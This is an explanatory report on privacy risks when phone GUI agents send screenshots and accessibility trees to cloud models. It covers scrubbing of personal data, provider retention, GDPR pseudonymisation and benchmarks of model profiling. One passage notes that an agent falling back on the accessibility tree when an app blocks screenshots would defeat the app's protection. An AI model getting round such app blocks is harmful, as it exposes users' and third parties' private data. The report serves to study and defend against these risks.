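# Sending app screens to cloud language models: privacy risks and the removal of personal data before upload

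## What a GUI agent sends to a hosted model

A GUI agent is software that uses an AI model to read an app's screen and then tap, type or scroll for the user. GUI stands for graphical user interface, the buttons, text and pictures through which people operate a phone. Because the agent uses the same interface as a person, it can order food or send money in ordinary apps without a special connection from the app's developer. Most GUI agents rely on a hosted model, a language model that runs on a company's servers, so the contents of the screen have to leave the phone. Phone screens often show personal data, also called PII (personally identifiable information), such as names, phone numbers, card details and other people's messages. PII is any information that identifies a person or relates to an identifiable one.

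These agents are already consumer products. Google's help page *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* describes a beta feature for Pixel 10 and Galaxy S26 phones that books rides and orders food and groceries. In *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, Singh (2026) used it for all three. The user first has to let Gemini read and operate other apps' screens. Google advises against using the feature for tasks that involve sensitive information, and Gemini may hand control back when a password or payment details are needed. These precautions help protect what the user types but do much less to protect what an app already displays, such as the home address on a ride-booking screen.

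A fictional user tells an agent, "Pay Dana Whitfield 48.20 for dinner." The payment screen shows Dana's name, her face photo, her phone number (555-0142) and her address (350 5th Avenue, Apt. 24B). Below them is the card that the app will charge, 4111 1111 1111 1111. A notification banner has appeared over the top of the screen with a message from Tom, who writes that the clinic has moved his appointment to Thursday.

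The agent needs very little of this, only enough to confirm the recipient, fill in the amount and find the Pay button. Everything else leaves the phone only because it was on the same screen as something the task needed, which is known as incidental exposure. *CAPED* (Shen, 2026) lists contacts, messages, photos, files and health cues among the things that screenshots expose this way. Tom's message is the clearest case in the example because he has nothing to do with the dinner.

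### The agent loop

An agent works in a cycle that developers call the agent loop. As Anthropic's *Computer use tool* defines it, the model requests an action, the application carries it out and returns the result, and the two repeat this without input from the user. Schmid (2026), in *Controlling Android with Gemini 3.7 Flash and 150 lines of Python*, published a small working version for Android. With the payment task it would run as follows:

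1. The program takes a screenshot through the Android Debug Bridge (ADB), a command-line tool for controlling a phone from a computer, and encodes the image so that it fits in a web request.
2. It uploads the image together with the instruction to pay Dana Whitfield.
3. The model returns an action, for example a click at x = 884, y = 190, with a short statement of its purpose. The coordinates run from 0 to 999 in each direction, whatever the phone's resolution.
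4. The program converts the coordinates to pixels and taps. On a screen of 1080 by 1920 pixels, this click lands about 955 pixels across and 365 down.
5. The program takes a fresh screenshot and uploads it, with an identifier that ties it to the previous exchange. The cycle then returns to step 3, and it ends when the model answers in plain text with no further action.

The upload includes text as well as the screenshot. The instruction names Dana, so her name would still be in the request even if the image were perfectly cleaned. The request can also include other text. For example, the browser sample in Google's developer documentation sends the address of the current page with every screenshot. The model's response can contain personal data too. If the agent has to search for Dana, the model must return an action that types her name, and the phone needs the real name at that point for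 the search to work.

A single task can also require many uploads. Paying Dana might take the agent from the home screen, with its icons for every installed app, through a list of recent contacts to the payment screen and then a receipt. In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran three GUI agents on AndroidWorld, a benchmark with 116 task templates in 20 Android apps, and the agents averaged between 15.5 and 18.4 steps per task. On MobileWorld, whose tasks are longer and more often span several apps, the averages ranged from 25.6 to 39.7. At one screenshot per step, a longer task can send the provider dozens of pictures of the phone. Some systems reduce the number a little. Anthropic, for example, lets its model return a short batch of actions at once, such as a click, some typing and a new screenshot.

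### Why the model usually runs on a server

The usual reason for using a hosted model is computing power. *PriMobiBench* (Cen, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of privacy leakage from phone agents, reports that the reasoning these agents require often exceeds what a phone can compute. Success rates partly support this explanation. *AndroidFlux* (2026) re-ran several agents on AndroidWorld and reports a success rate of 81.9% for an agent built on Google's hosted Gemini Flash 3.0, against 67.2% for a 2-billion-parameter model that may be small enough to run on a phone. But an agent built on a 32-billion-parameter model reached only 65.5%, so model size alone does not determine success.

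General-purpose models have a larger lead on commercial apps. In *AndroidDaily* (2026), a benchmark of closed-source apps, Gemini 3 Flash completed 62.0% of tasks, while the best model built specifically for operating interfaces completed 42.3%. That specialized model is also a large closed system, so the comparison is evidence about general ability but little evidence about phones in particular.

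Speed used to be a second obstacle. *AutoDroid* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024), one of the first phone agents built on large language models, tested a 7-billion-parameter model on a phone and on a server with a single graphics card. On five sample screens, the phone took 23 to 40 seconds per step and the server took 4 to 9. Even after extra training on the apps in question, the small model completed 41.1% of tasks, while the hosted GPT-4 completed 71.3%.

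Phones have improved since. *Building Fully On-Device GUI Agents with Mobile NPUs* (2026) presents an agent that makes every decision on a Xiaomi 17, with no cloud model or remote server, so nothing is uploaded to a model provider. Anyone who wants to use the stronger hosted models still has to send them some form of the screen, and that form determines much of what other information is sent with it.

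### One screen in three forms

Engineers call that form the screen representation. The simplest is a screenshot, which contains everything the user can see. In the example, it shows all of Dana's details, the card, the photo and Tom's message. None of these items is labeled. The card number is only a pattern of pixels, so software must find it before removing it.

The second form is the accessibility tree, also called the XML view hierarchy. It is the operating system's structured list of on-screen elements with their text, type and position, and its original purpose was to serve screen readers, programs that speak the screen aloud to blind users. Part of the payment screen, much shortened, might look like this:

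```
<node class="ImageView" content-desc="" bounds="[48,300][192,444]"/>
<node class="TextView" text="Dana Whitfield" bounds="[216,300][760,356]"/>
<node class="TextView" text="555-0142" bounds="[216,364][480,404]"/>
<node class="TextView" text="350 5th Avenue, Apt. 24B" bounds="[216,412][820,452]"/>
<node class="TextView" text="4111 1111 1111 1111" bounds="[48,560][620,610]"/>
<node class="EditText" text="" bounds="[48,700][1032,800]"/>
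<node class="Button" text="Pay" bounds="[48,1700][1032,1820]"/>
```

All of Dana's written details appear as clean, searchable text, but her photo is only a rectangle. If the developer had filled in the description with "Photo of Dana Whitfield", her name would appear a second time, in a place that is easy to overlook.

Developers often leave such descriptions out. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (2026) reports that in the newer of the app-screen collections it examines, about 43% of the elements that need a description have none. For input controls, the figure is 73%. For example, the 48.20 belongs in the empty text field above, but nothing in the tree marks that field as the amount. Schmid notes that games that draw their own graphics and web pages inside apps often expose no elements, so their content is missing from the tree. The tree also includes hidden and off-screen elements,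 according to *Do LLMs Need to See Everything?* (2026), which compares text and screenshots as input. A user who looks at the phone to check what the agent is about to upload would not see those elements.

The third form is condensed text. A raw tree is long, about 40,000 tokens per screen on average by the count of Wen and colleagues (a token is the word fragment in which language models measure text), so early agents rewrote it as a few lines in the style of HTML, the language of web pages. AutoDroid uses five kinds of tag, numbers the elements, and merges text that belongs to the same tappable item. The payment screen would come out roughly as:

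```
<button id=0>Dana Whitfield<br>555-0142<br>350 5th Avenue, Apt. 24B</button>
<p id=1>4111 1111 1111 1111</p>
<input id=2></input>
<button id=3>Pay</button>
```

The model then answers with an element number instead of coordinates: element 2, input, "48.20". AutoDroid's prompts averaged 339 tokens. *MobileGPT* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reports that a similar conversion cut the number of tokens by 84.6%. The conversion removes the layout and the photo but leaves Dana's name, number, address and the card unchanged. The photo is removed because MobileGPT's rule drops elements that are neither interactive nor meaningful as text.

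A short text description of a screen can contain more personal data than a screenshot. AutoDroid scrolls through every scrollable part of a screen before it composes the prompt, so the model does not have to output scroll actions. If the payment screen continues below the visible area with a list of past payments, AutoDroid uploads those names and amounts too.

| Item on the payment screen | Screenshot | Accessibility tree | Condensed text |
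|---|---|---|---|
| Dana's name, phone number and address | Yes, as pixels | Yes, as text | Yes, as text |
| Card number | Yes, as pixels | Yes, as text | Yes, as text |
| Face photo | Yes | Position, plus any description | Usually absent |
| Tom's message in the banner | Yes | Only if the agent also collects the system's own windows | Same as the tree |
| Past payments further down | No | Sometimes | Yes, if the agent scrolls first |

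An agent that doesn't use the screen can still upload personal data. Gu and colleagues tested coding agents that control Android by typing ADB commands and reading the text that comes back, with no screenshot or tree. The best of them, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, completed 71.8% of AndroidWorld tasks, slightly more than the best GUI agent in the same test (69.3%). These agents are worse for privacy in one respect, because they read private storage directly, without the permission prompts that ordinary apps face when accessing each other's data, and everything they read goes to the model provider at every step. To find Dana's number, such an agent might query the contacts database and receive the whole address book.

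### The parts of a protection layer

A scrubbing layer is local software that removes personal data from what the agent uploads and later puts the real values back. Its first component is the detector, which marks personal data in text or images; many papers call it a PII scanner. A simple rule can catch a card number because it follows a fixed format. Names have no fixed format, so detectors find them with named-entity recognition (NER), in which a model labels words as names, places, organisations and so on. Neither method works on a screenshot until optical character recognition (OCR) has turned the text in the image into characters.

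OCR can also split an address into fragments. Dana's address comes from an example in *PrivacyGuard* (Yuan and Li, 2026), a protection system for cloud agents. In that example, a later screen may show "5th Ave." in one OCR region and "Apt. 24B" in another, and neither fragment exactly matches the address the system saw before.

After the detector marks a value, the layer can replace it with a placeholder. For example, it can send PHONE_1 to the server instead of 555-0142, while a table on the phone maps the placeholder to the real number.

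A detector's recall is the share of the personal data that it finds, and its precision is the share of the items it marks that really are personal data. Suppose the payment screen holds six items of personal data: name, phone number, address, card number, photo and Tom's message. A detector marks the name, the phone number and the card number, but also the word "Pay", which it mistakes for a surname. Its recall is 50%, because it found three of the six items, and its precision is 75%, because three of its four marks were right. Any personal data the detector misses goes to the server, and a false mark can hide a button that the agent has to press.

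### From text to screenshots

Developers have been removing personal data from screens before upload for about as long as they have been building phone agents on large language models. AutoDroid, first released in 2023, had a privacy filter between the component that writes the prompt and the cloud model. The filter scanned the text for personal data such as names, phone numbers and email addresses, and replaced what it found with harmless words.

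Lee and colleagues, who published MobileGPT the same year, warned that screens contain names and phone numbers that are then sent to the model, and they suggested a scanner that replaces this data with placeholders. The safeguard they built into the agent lets the model ask the user for confirmation before steps such as accepting terms of service or making a payment. This can prevent a wrong payment but does not protect privacy, because the model has to receive the payment screen before it can ask.

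Both systems worked mainly from text, so a text scanner could inspect nearly everything they sent, even if it didn't recognise all the personal data in it. Screenshots have since become the dominant input. Of the ten representative agents and models that Cen and colleagues compare, six take only screenshots and four take a screenshot together with the accessibility tree. Screenshots are easy to obtain, work across apps and devices, and show the model what the user sees.

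The four agents that combine the tree and the image also have the four highest AndroidWorld scores in that comparison, from 76.7% to 84.5%. Three of them run on GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the scores may be due more to the model than to the input. The combination is the hardest case for a scrubbing layer because the same phone number is uploaded twice, as text in the tree and as pixels in the image. Removing it from the tree doesn't help if it is still legible in the image. A text scanner also can't detect Dana's photo.

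## Find out who receives the screen and how long it is kept

The number of companies that receive Dana's payment screen depends on the agent's design. Schmid's small program sends each screenshot straight to Google through an API (application programming interface), which lets other people's software call a hosted model. A commercial agent often sends the screen to its developer's servers first, and those servers pass it on to the model provider. Some developers also use a router, a service that accepts requests in one format and forwards each to one of many providers, such as the cheapest.

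Encryption protects the screen while it travels between these companies, but each company decrypts the request to handle it. Each can therefore read the screenshot and store a copy under its own terms. Even if the provider deletes its copy after 30 days, a developer who logs every request to investigate failed tasks may still have one a year later. A router can also switch providers halfway through a task, so screenshots from a single payment may fall under two companies' terms. Anyone judging an agent needs the full list of recipients from its developer, because it can't be worked out from the model's name.

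### Logs, reviewers, courts and attackers

Providers store copies for their own purposes. OpenAI's abuse monitoring logs, which help it enforce its usage policies, can contain prompts, responses and data derived from them, such as the output of automatic classifiers. According to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google also collects the model's thinking steps, which may name Dana just as the instruction does.

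When Gemini operates an Android app, it takes screenshots that, in Google's words, "can include any info visible in the app". If the user has left on Keep activity, a setting that saves their Gemini history, trained reviewers examine some of these screenshots, and Google uses them to improve its services. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside contractors, but this doesn't change the screenshots. A reviewer who opened the payment screen would still see all of Dana's details and Tom's message.

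Turning off Keep activity ends human review for product improvement, but Google may still use reviewers to protect its users and the public. Users can also share chats by accident while the setting is off, because sending Google feedback about a failed task also sends up to the last 24 hours of chats, including any uploads. Google may keep that material for three years.

A court can extend any of these periods. In May 2025 a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, because the New York Times and other publishers wanted them as evidence in their copyright suit. The order covered consumer chats that users had already deleted and API traffic from customers without a special no-retention agreement. OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended that September. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations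 after removing identifying details. Those conversations had been on OpenAI's servers for months or years, and the people in them had no part in the lawsuit.

All of this processing is lawful or at least openly declared. But the data can also reach people who have no right to it, and the logs are an obvious target. In January 2025 researchers at the security company Wiz found a database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese model developer, open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million lines of logs, some containing users' chats in readable text. DeepSeek secured the database soon after Wiz reported it. The exposed data was chat text rather than phone screenshots, but an agent's prompts can end up in the same sort of log.

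### Current retention and training terms

An attacker or a court can only obtain what a company still has, so the retention period matters as much as the list of recipients. Companies often apply different terms to their consumer apps and their APIs. The table covers OpenAI's API, ChatGPT agent and the Gemini app. ChatGPT agent is a consumer feature that uses a browser on OpenAI's servers, so it receives web pages rather than the user's phone screen.

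| Service | How long the provider keeps the data | Use for training |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Abuse logs for up to 30 days, longer if the law requires it | No, unless the customer opts in |
| ChatGPT agent, Plus and Pro plans | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 90 days more | Only if the user has opted in |
| Gemini app, Keep activity on | 18 months by default; up to 3 years for chats that reviewers have seen | Yes |
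| Gemini app, Keep activity off | 72 hours before the November 2026 change, about two months after it | No, unless the user sends feedback |

The ninety-day period for agent screenshots is three times as long as the one for ordinary ChatGPT conversations, which OpenAI schedules for permanent deletion within 30 days, according to its *Data retention in the ChatGPT macOS app*. Both periods start only when the user deletes something, so screenshots in a chat that is never deleted stay on OpenAI's servers indefinitely. OpenAI promises business customers of ChatGPT agent that it won't train on their data by default. Some API customers can arrange zero data retention, which keeps eligible prompts and responses out of the abuse logs, though OpenAI still keeps images that its systems flag as apparent child sexual abuse material.

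At Google, too, deleting chat history doesn't remove copies of chats that reviewers have seen. Those copies are no longer tied to the user's account, and Google can keep them for up to three years. For work and school accounts, the administrator chooses how long history is kept. The default is 18 months, and Google's *Turn the Gemini App on or off* lists 3 months, 36 months, or no history as the alternatives.

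In November 2026, several outlets correctly reported that Google would keep Gemini chats for longer when a user has switched history off. Google already kept these chats for 72 hours and will now keep them for around two months. The same update splits one setting into two, so that users can save chats without offering them for training, as McNeal (2026) explains in *Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training*. Google announced a global rollout over the following weeks, so in early December some accounts may still follow the 72-hour rule.

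McNeal reports that the new settings are off by default. Under the old system, Google turned Keep activity on by default for adults, so existing users should check whether it is still on. According to Google's October notice, Keep activity covers screenshots from app automation, while a separate setting covers screens shared in Gemini Live, the voice and video mode. A user who declined only the Live setting would not have protected the payment screen. Gemini's tasks in a remote browser work only with Keep activity on.

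Google's developer terms differ for paid and unpaid use. On the unpaid tier of the Gemini API, Google may use prompts to improve its products, human reviewers may read them, and Google tells developers not to submit personal information. On the paid tier, Google doesn't use prompts to improve its products, and it applies the paid terms to everyone in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Someone in the United States who tries a program like Schmid's with a free key would therefore send Dana's address to Google under the less protective unpaid terms.

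Under consumer terms that took effect in autumn 2025, Anthropic keeps chats for up to five years if the user allows training on them and for 30 days if not. The change does not apply to its API or business products, and an agent built on its computer use tool normally runs through the API.

The strictest stated terms came from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which launched its Doubao assistant in December 2025 as a built-in agent on a ZTE phone. ByteDance said that the assistant needs to read the screen to operate the phone, but that its servers don't store the screens and that it doesn't train models on them. Users can't verify the claims about storage and training from the phone, because they concern what happens on ByteDance's own machines.

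If a user gives an agent one task a day and each task takes 25 screenshots, which is slightly below the lowest average on MobileWorld, a provider that keeps everything for 72 hours holds about 75 screenshots of that person's phone at any time. A provider that keeps them for two months holds 1,500, and one that keeps them for 18 months holds close to 13,700.

### How apps and platforms block agents

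Apps have an interest in keeping agents out, and messaging apps have the strongest case. Signal uses end-to-end encryption, so only the sender's and the recipient's devices can read a message. But the recipient's phone has to display the message as plain text, and an assistant that reads the screen gets it too. On 20 November 2026, Signal announced that it would block assistants from reading its screen. According to *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*, a statement by Signal's president (Whittaker, 2026), the app prevents screenshots on iOS 27. On Android, it prevents them when it detects an assistant trying to capture the screen.

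The protection is on by default, as Klosowski (2026) notes in *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*, a post for the digital rights group EFF. While it is on, users cannot take their own screenshots in Signal. They can switch it off, according to Keverenge (2026) in *Signal is blocking screenshots to prevent Gemini and Siri AI from scanning*. If they do, the other people in their chats lose protection too, probably without finding out.

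Whittaker calls the remedy incomplete. An agent might still retrieve Signal content from files on the device, and Signal can't yet offer the block on Mac computers. In the payment example, if Tom had sent his message through Signal, blocking screenshots inside Signal wouldn't keep the message out of the picture, because the operating system draws the notification banner outside Signal's window. The user would have to hide message previews in notifications. Whittaker wants developers to be able to withhold notifications from AI systems, along with screen reading and file access.

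She also asks Apple, Google and Microsoft for better documentation, because Signal's engineers spent months on forensic work trying to learn how the built-in agents get app data. She thinks confidential computing, which processes data on servers designed to keep out even their operator, isn't enough, because the operating system companies would still decide what the guarantee covers.

Android has long let developers set an option called FLAG_SECURE on a window to keep it out of screenshots, which usually show a black area instead. Many banking apps use it. The option covers only pixels, so an agent with accessibility access may still receive the window's text through the accessibility tree. A program that falls back on the tree whenever a screenshot comes out black would defeat the app's protection.

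Google has added a defence against apps that read the screen through accessibility access. *Enhancing Android security* (Manuel and Clifford, 2025) describes a one-line setting that lets developers mark parts of a screen as sensitive. Android then withholds those parts from any app that hasn't declared itself an accessibility tool. The article presents the setting as protection against malware, but it applies equally to legitimate agents. A stricter version may follow. In February 2026, *Android's Advanced Protection Mode now targets your favorite customization, automation apps* (Android Authority, 2026) reported that Google was testing a change that removes accessibility access from all apps that aren't declared accessibility tools on phones in the high-security mode. Whittaker wants more tools against third-party agents such as Meta's Muse, which often rely on accessibility settings intended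 for disabled users.

These measures restrict ordinary apps, but they restrict the phone's manufacturer only as far as it chooses, because Android reserves some permissions for software that the manufacturer installs, including one for capturing protected windows. The Doubao assistant had similar privileged access, which let it tap and type in other apps. Within days of its launch, users reported that WeChat, China's dominant messaging app, had logged them out or warned them about unusual activity. Tencent, which owns WeChat, said that the assistant may have triggered existing security measures. ByteDance withdrew the assistant's ability to operate WeChat and soon afterwards restricted its use in banking and payment apps.

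Privacy is only one of the reasons companies block AI agents. SC Media's *Signal blocks AI agents from accessing private messages* (2026) groups Signal's move with barriers that Amazon, Walmart and several financial institutions have put up against AI bots. A shop that sells advertising space has commercial reasons to prefer human visitors, and a bank has to worry about fraud. An agent's builder sees the same black screen in each case and should treat it as a refusal.

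### People on someone else's screen

The user, not Dana or Tom, accepted the terms of service and controls the settings described above. Dana can't switch off Keep activity on a friend's account, and she has no practical way to learn that a copy of her address is on a server.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives Dana some rights. It exempts people who process data for purely personal or household purposes, so the user probably breaks no rule by letting an agent read Dana's details to pay for dinner. The exemption doesn't cover the companies that supply the service. Google says in its notice that it processes data about other people to answer a user's request. In Europe it relies on legitimate interests, a legal basis that needs no consent but obliges the company to weigh its interests against those of the person concerned. Dana could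 object, but she would first have to know about the processing, and Google would then have to find her in pictures stored under somebody else's account.

Tom's message raises a harder legal problem because it mentions a clinic appointment and so probably counts as health data. The GDPR prohibits the processing of health data unless one of a short list of exceptions applies, such as explicit consent, and legitimate interests are not on the list. The agent didn't need the message, the user didn't choose to share it, and Tom doesn't know that it left the phone. Google asks users to get permission before they record other people in a Live chat, but a user can't get the sender's permission before a banner appears in the middle of a payment.

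### Whether a scrubbed screen is still personal data

The GDPR's principle of data minimisation requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. This duty falls on the controller, which decides why and how the data is processed. For a commercial agent, the controller is usually the developer, while a model provider that only handles requests on the developer's instructions is a processor. A developer who uploads Tom's message to find a Pay button would struggle to show that the message was necessary. Removing the message before upload is a direct way to comply.

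Replacing Dana's phone number with PHONE_1 is a different measure, which the GDPR calls pseudonymisation. The data can no longer be linked to a person without additional information, which is kept separately. In a scrubbing layer, that information is the mapping table, which stores the real values on the phone. The scrubbed screen is clearly still personal data for whoever controls the table, but lawyers have argued for years about whether it is also personal data for a recipient who never sees the table.

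In January 2025, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, published draft guidelines on pseudonymisation for consultation. Under the draft, data is personal if someone could link it to a person using additional information, even if different parties hold the data and the additional information. On this strict reading, placeholders would not change the legal status of what the model provider receives.

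The EU Court of Justice rejected such a general rule on 4 September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It passed some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte with a code in place of each commenter's name. The SRB alone held the list linking codes to names. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions, that the SRB had not told them about Deloitte. The case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data the same way the GDPR does.

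The Court held that pseudonymised data may not be personal data for a recipient if the recipient has no means that it is reasonably likely to use to identify the people concerned. The comments remained personal data for the SRB, which held the key. The Court assessed the duty to inform people from the SRB's point of view at the time it collected the comments. The SRB therefore had to name Deloitte as a recipient whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone. The Court sent the case back to the lower court.

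The ruling helps the developer of a GUI agent less than it seems to. A developer who is subject to the GDPR should still tell people that a model provider receives their screens, even when placeholders replace the personal data. The provider is often better able to identify the user than Deloitte was to identify the people in its data, because it may have the user's account, payment details and network address. A scrubbed screen can therefore still be personal data about the user even if it contains no trace of Dana. A screenshot would also be hard to call anonymous if the scrubbing layer replaced every written value but left Dana's photo. The ruling is most useful to a developer who sends only scrubbed text, through an account that doesn't identify the individual user, to a provider that has agreed by contract not to try to identify anyone.

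The Board's draft is still useful for its idea of a pseudonymisation domain, the group of people who should be unable to link the data to a person. A developer has to decide who belongs to that group before choosing what to remove. For a phone agent, it should include the router's operator, the provider, its reviewers and anyone who might obtain the logs later. Some of them may have other information to compare with the screen, and a person's employer, neighbourhood and weekly appointments can be enough to identify that person without a name.

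## Estimate what can be learned from the screens

Before choosing what to remove, a developer needs a realistic estimate of what a recipient could learn from unprotected screens. A direct identifier is a value that identifies a person by itself, such as Dana's full name or phone number, and anyone who opens the screenshot can read it. An inferred attribute is a fact that isn't shown on the screen but could be worked out from it, such as a person's income or health.

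Cen and colleagues measured how much of each a model can recover from an agent's screenshots. In their scenario, the recipient sees only what the agent uploads during ordinary tasks and can't influence the agent. They asked a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, to act as the recipient and build a profile of the phone's owner.

### How the benchmark works

The researchers invented 50 people so that they would know the right answer for every attribute. They drew each person's gender, occupation, income level, interests, shopping preference and medical profile from short lists. A language model then filled in the rest of the 25 attributes, keeping each person's attributes consistent with one another. The attributes cover health, finances, habits and preferences, identifiers such as name and email address, and social facts such as marital status.

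An agent carried out set tasks in 16 Android apps, including Amazon, Uber Eats, Chrome and Contacts. Pairing the invented people with these tasks produced 320 samples, with an average of 11.4 screenshots each. The researchers inserted 2,960 pieces of personal data, about nine per sample. They entered 68% of these into the phone or app before taking the screenshot, so the app displayed them normally. For the other 32%, such as recommendations that an app generates itself, an image model repainted part of the finished screenshot.

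The model acting as the recipient worked in two stages, recognition and profile construction. It first went through the screenshots in order and listed the personal data on each, then used that list to fill in the owner's attributes. Another model checked the answers against the invented person's record.

### Results by model

The table gives the share of attributes each model got right in the final profile when prompted to reason step by step.

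| Model | Direct identifiers | Inferred attributes | All attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5VL-7B | 58.9% | 25.9% | 40.1% |
| Gemma3-27B | 62.1% | 36.7% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5VL-72B | 81.7% | 37.0% | 56.2% |
| GLM-4.5V | 76.2% | 48.3% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 83.3% | 59.1% | 69.5% |

Every model did better on direct identifiers than on inferred attributes. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model nearly matched GPT-5-mini on direct identifiers but fell far behind on inferred attributes, mainly because it made poor use of the clues it found. Only 54% of the inferred attributes it picked up during recognition were correct in the profile, compared with 77% for GPT-5-mini.

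Accuracy varied widely between attributes. GPT-5-mini got names, genders, phone numbers and email addresses right 87% to 93% of the time, and payment cards and income levels 82% to 88% of the time. Most models scored below 50% on habits and preferences, and below 20% on some of them. App icons, contact lists and profile pages were the most reliable clues, while status bar symbols, gallery thumbnails and advertisements were the least reliable.

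The result also depends on how hard the recipient tries. GPT-5-mini recovered 41.7% of the attributes when the prompt let it describe the user in its own way, 66.8% when the prompt listed the attributes, and 71.2% after several rounds of refinement. A company that sets out to profile users would therefore learn much more from the same screenshots than one that doesn't.

### Two figures for the same recognition rate

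Cen and colleagues give GPT-5-mini's overall recognition rate as 74.7% in their main results, but as 82.5% in the abstract and in the baseline for their masking experiment. Judging by their other numbers, 82.5% is almost certainly right.

They report that 92.6% of the direct identifiers that GPT-5-mini recognised were correct in the profile, as were 76.9% of the inferred attributes. Dividing the profile results by these shares gives recognition rates of about 90% for direct identifiers and 77% for inferred attributes. The overall recognition rate must lie between the two, but 74.7% is below both. The profile results also imply that about 43% of the scored attributes were direct identifiers, which gives a weighted overall rate of 82.5%.

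The main results seem to contain the same kind of error for other models. The calculation reproduces the masking experiment's baseline for four of the five models, but for Gemma3-27B it gives 55%, compared with published figures of 49.9% and 65.2%.

### Repeated exposure, iPhones and what users notice

To study repeated exposure, the researchers had each model build the profile five times from the same screenshots, with its earlier answers still in the conversation. The smallest model improved from 33.7% to 52.3%, and GPT-5-mini gained 8.2 percentage points. The models received no new screenshots, so these gains reflect repeated analysis of the same data. A provider could repeat the analysis for as long as it keeps the files.

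To come closer to continued use, the researchers also combined tasks from different apps as if one person had carried them out, and the profiles became more complete with each added app. They also followed 50 invented users through four tasks each, changing about three habits or preferences between tasks. GPT-5-mini, starting afresh with each task, identified the new value in 308 of 451 cases (68.3%). Changing habits would therefore give someone little protection, because the next few screenshots would usually show the change.

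The risk also exists on iOS. On screens that the researchers collected by hand from iOS 26, GPT-5-mini recognised 78.6% of the personal data and got 65.2% of profile attributes right, slightly less than on Android.

Users notice only some of this exposure. Sixteen participants read about a fictional phone owner, viewed an agent's screenshots and rated how far each type of personal data was at risk, on a scale from 1 to 5. After viewing unprotected screenshots, 13 of the 16 rated the overall risk as high. Yet the models had correctly inferred the attribute in 32% of the cases that participants rated 1 to 3 (low-risk or uncertain). Participants underestimated the risk most for facts such as occupation and interests.

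The study was small and used only two fictional people, and a rating of 3 indicates doubt rather than confidence that the data is safe. The models also failed in the other 68% of these cases, so the participants were often right. Still, an agent that relied on users to approve each screen before upload would let through some facts that a model could work out.

### What synthetic data and a model judge do to the numbers

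The researchers checked whether repainting the screenshots had made the benchmark too easy, which could happen if the inserted text looked out of place. The editing doesn't seem to have inflated the results. GPT-5-mini recognised 82.9% of the data that apps had displayed normally and 81.7% of the repainted data. On unmodified screenshots that already contained personal data, it recognised 81.2% of that data and got 72.4% of profile attributes right.

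Using invented people may have made personal details easier to guess. The researchers wanted each profile to be coherent, with an income that suited the occupation and habits that suited the interests. A language model filled in those details, so an invented engineer probably has the income and hobbies that a language model expects of an engineer. Another language model can guess these more easily than those of a real engineer, who may have large debts and no interest in technology.

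How well models infer income depends heavily on the material they are given. GPT-5-mini did far better than random guessing, which would be right about a quarter of the time because the benchmark has only four income levels. But in *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025), a benchmark of synthetic social media profiles, every model scored below 6 for income, while the best scored 78 for occupation. The two benchmarks use different scoring, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Income was probably harder to infer from the profiles because people rarely reveal it in posts, whereas shopping and payment screens contain plenty of evidence about money.

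A smaller concern is that the judge, GPT-5-mini, was also one of the models tested, so it could have favored its own answers. But it only had to decide whether an answer matched the record, and human reviewers agreed with it in 98.5% of the 400 cases they checked.

A more serious limitation is that the scoring treats a wrong answer the same as a blank one. The prompt also told the model which attributes to look for in each sample. The results therefore resemble recall and do not measure precision, so a recipient could not use them to estimate how many of the model's statements about a stranger are true.

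### How often the inferences are right on real phones

*Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (Radway, Robert and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of what language models can infer about people from data on their phones. The researchers built an app called Priva-See, which 465 adults in the United States installed on their phones. The app collected contacts, calendar entries, the current location and ten photos, and two open Llama models drew conclusions about the owner from this data. Each participant then rated five of the conclusions about themselves.

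Priva-See favored the phone's Screenshots folder when choosing photos, which was the closest it came to capturing the screen as a GUI agent does. Conclusions whose stated reasoning referred to screenshots were accurate 52.9% of the time, slightly more often than average.

Participants rated 48.8% of the conclusions accurate, 16.7% somewhat accurate, 30.9% inaccurate to some degree, and 3.6% neither accurate nor inaccurate. The selection favored accuracy, because the system picked the five conclusions that seemed most sensitive, specific and likely to be true. But the models were older than today's best and had only about three minutes per person, so Radway and colleagues regard the accuracy as a lower bound on what a large company could achieve.

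*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) describes a system that writes statements about a user from screenshots of their computer. The researchers tested its accuracy on emails instead, using 200 from each of 18 people. The participants judged 76% of the statements correct.

Income was the most common subject of Priva-See's errors, accounting for 33.3% of those that participants described. The models often inferred that someone living in a wealthy area was wealthy. People with low incomes were overrepresented in the study, which may have made this mistake more frequent. Another 18.7% of errors concerned dates or times, for example when an interest or activity had already ended. In 11.9%, the fact was true of someone else. One participant explained that the moderately high income was their husband's.

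Many conclusions were sensitive, and they often concerned other people. Medical conditions accounted for 8.5% of the conclusions. For example, the system inferred a possible pregnancy from a calendar entry with a person's name and the word "Ultrasound", and the participant confirmed that a sister-in-law was pregnant. Nearly a quarter of the conclusions concerned the user "or someone close to them". Even when such a conclusion is accurate, the recipient may not know whose illness or debt it describes.

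### What months of real screens reveal

Few studies have used screens from real phones over long periods. In *Daily Affect Fluctuations in Phone Screen Content Predict Anxiety and Depressive Symptoms*, Kelly, Chi and colleagues (2026) collected 111 million screenshots from 145 adults over a year, one every five seconds while the phone was in use. A model scored how positive or negative and how calm or exciting each image was, and participants reported their symptoms every two weeks.

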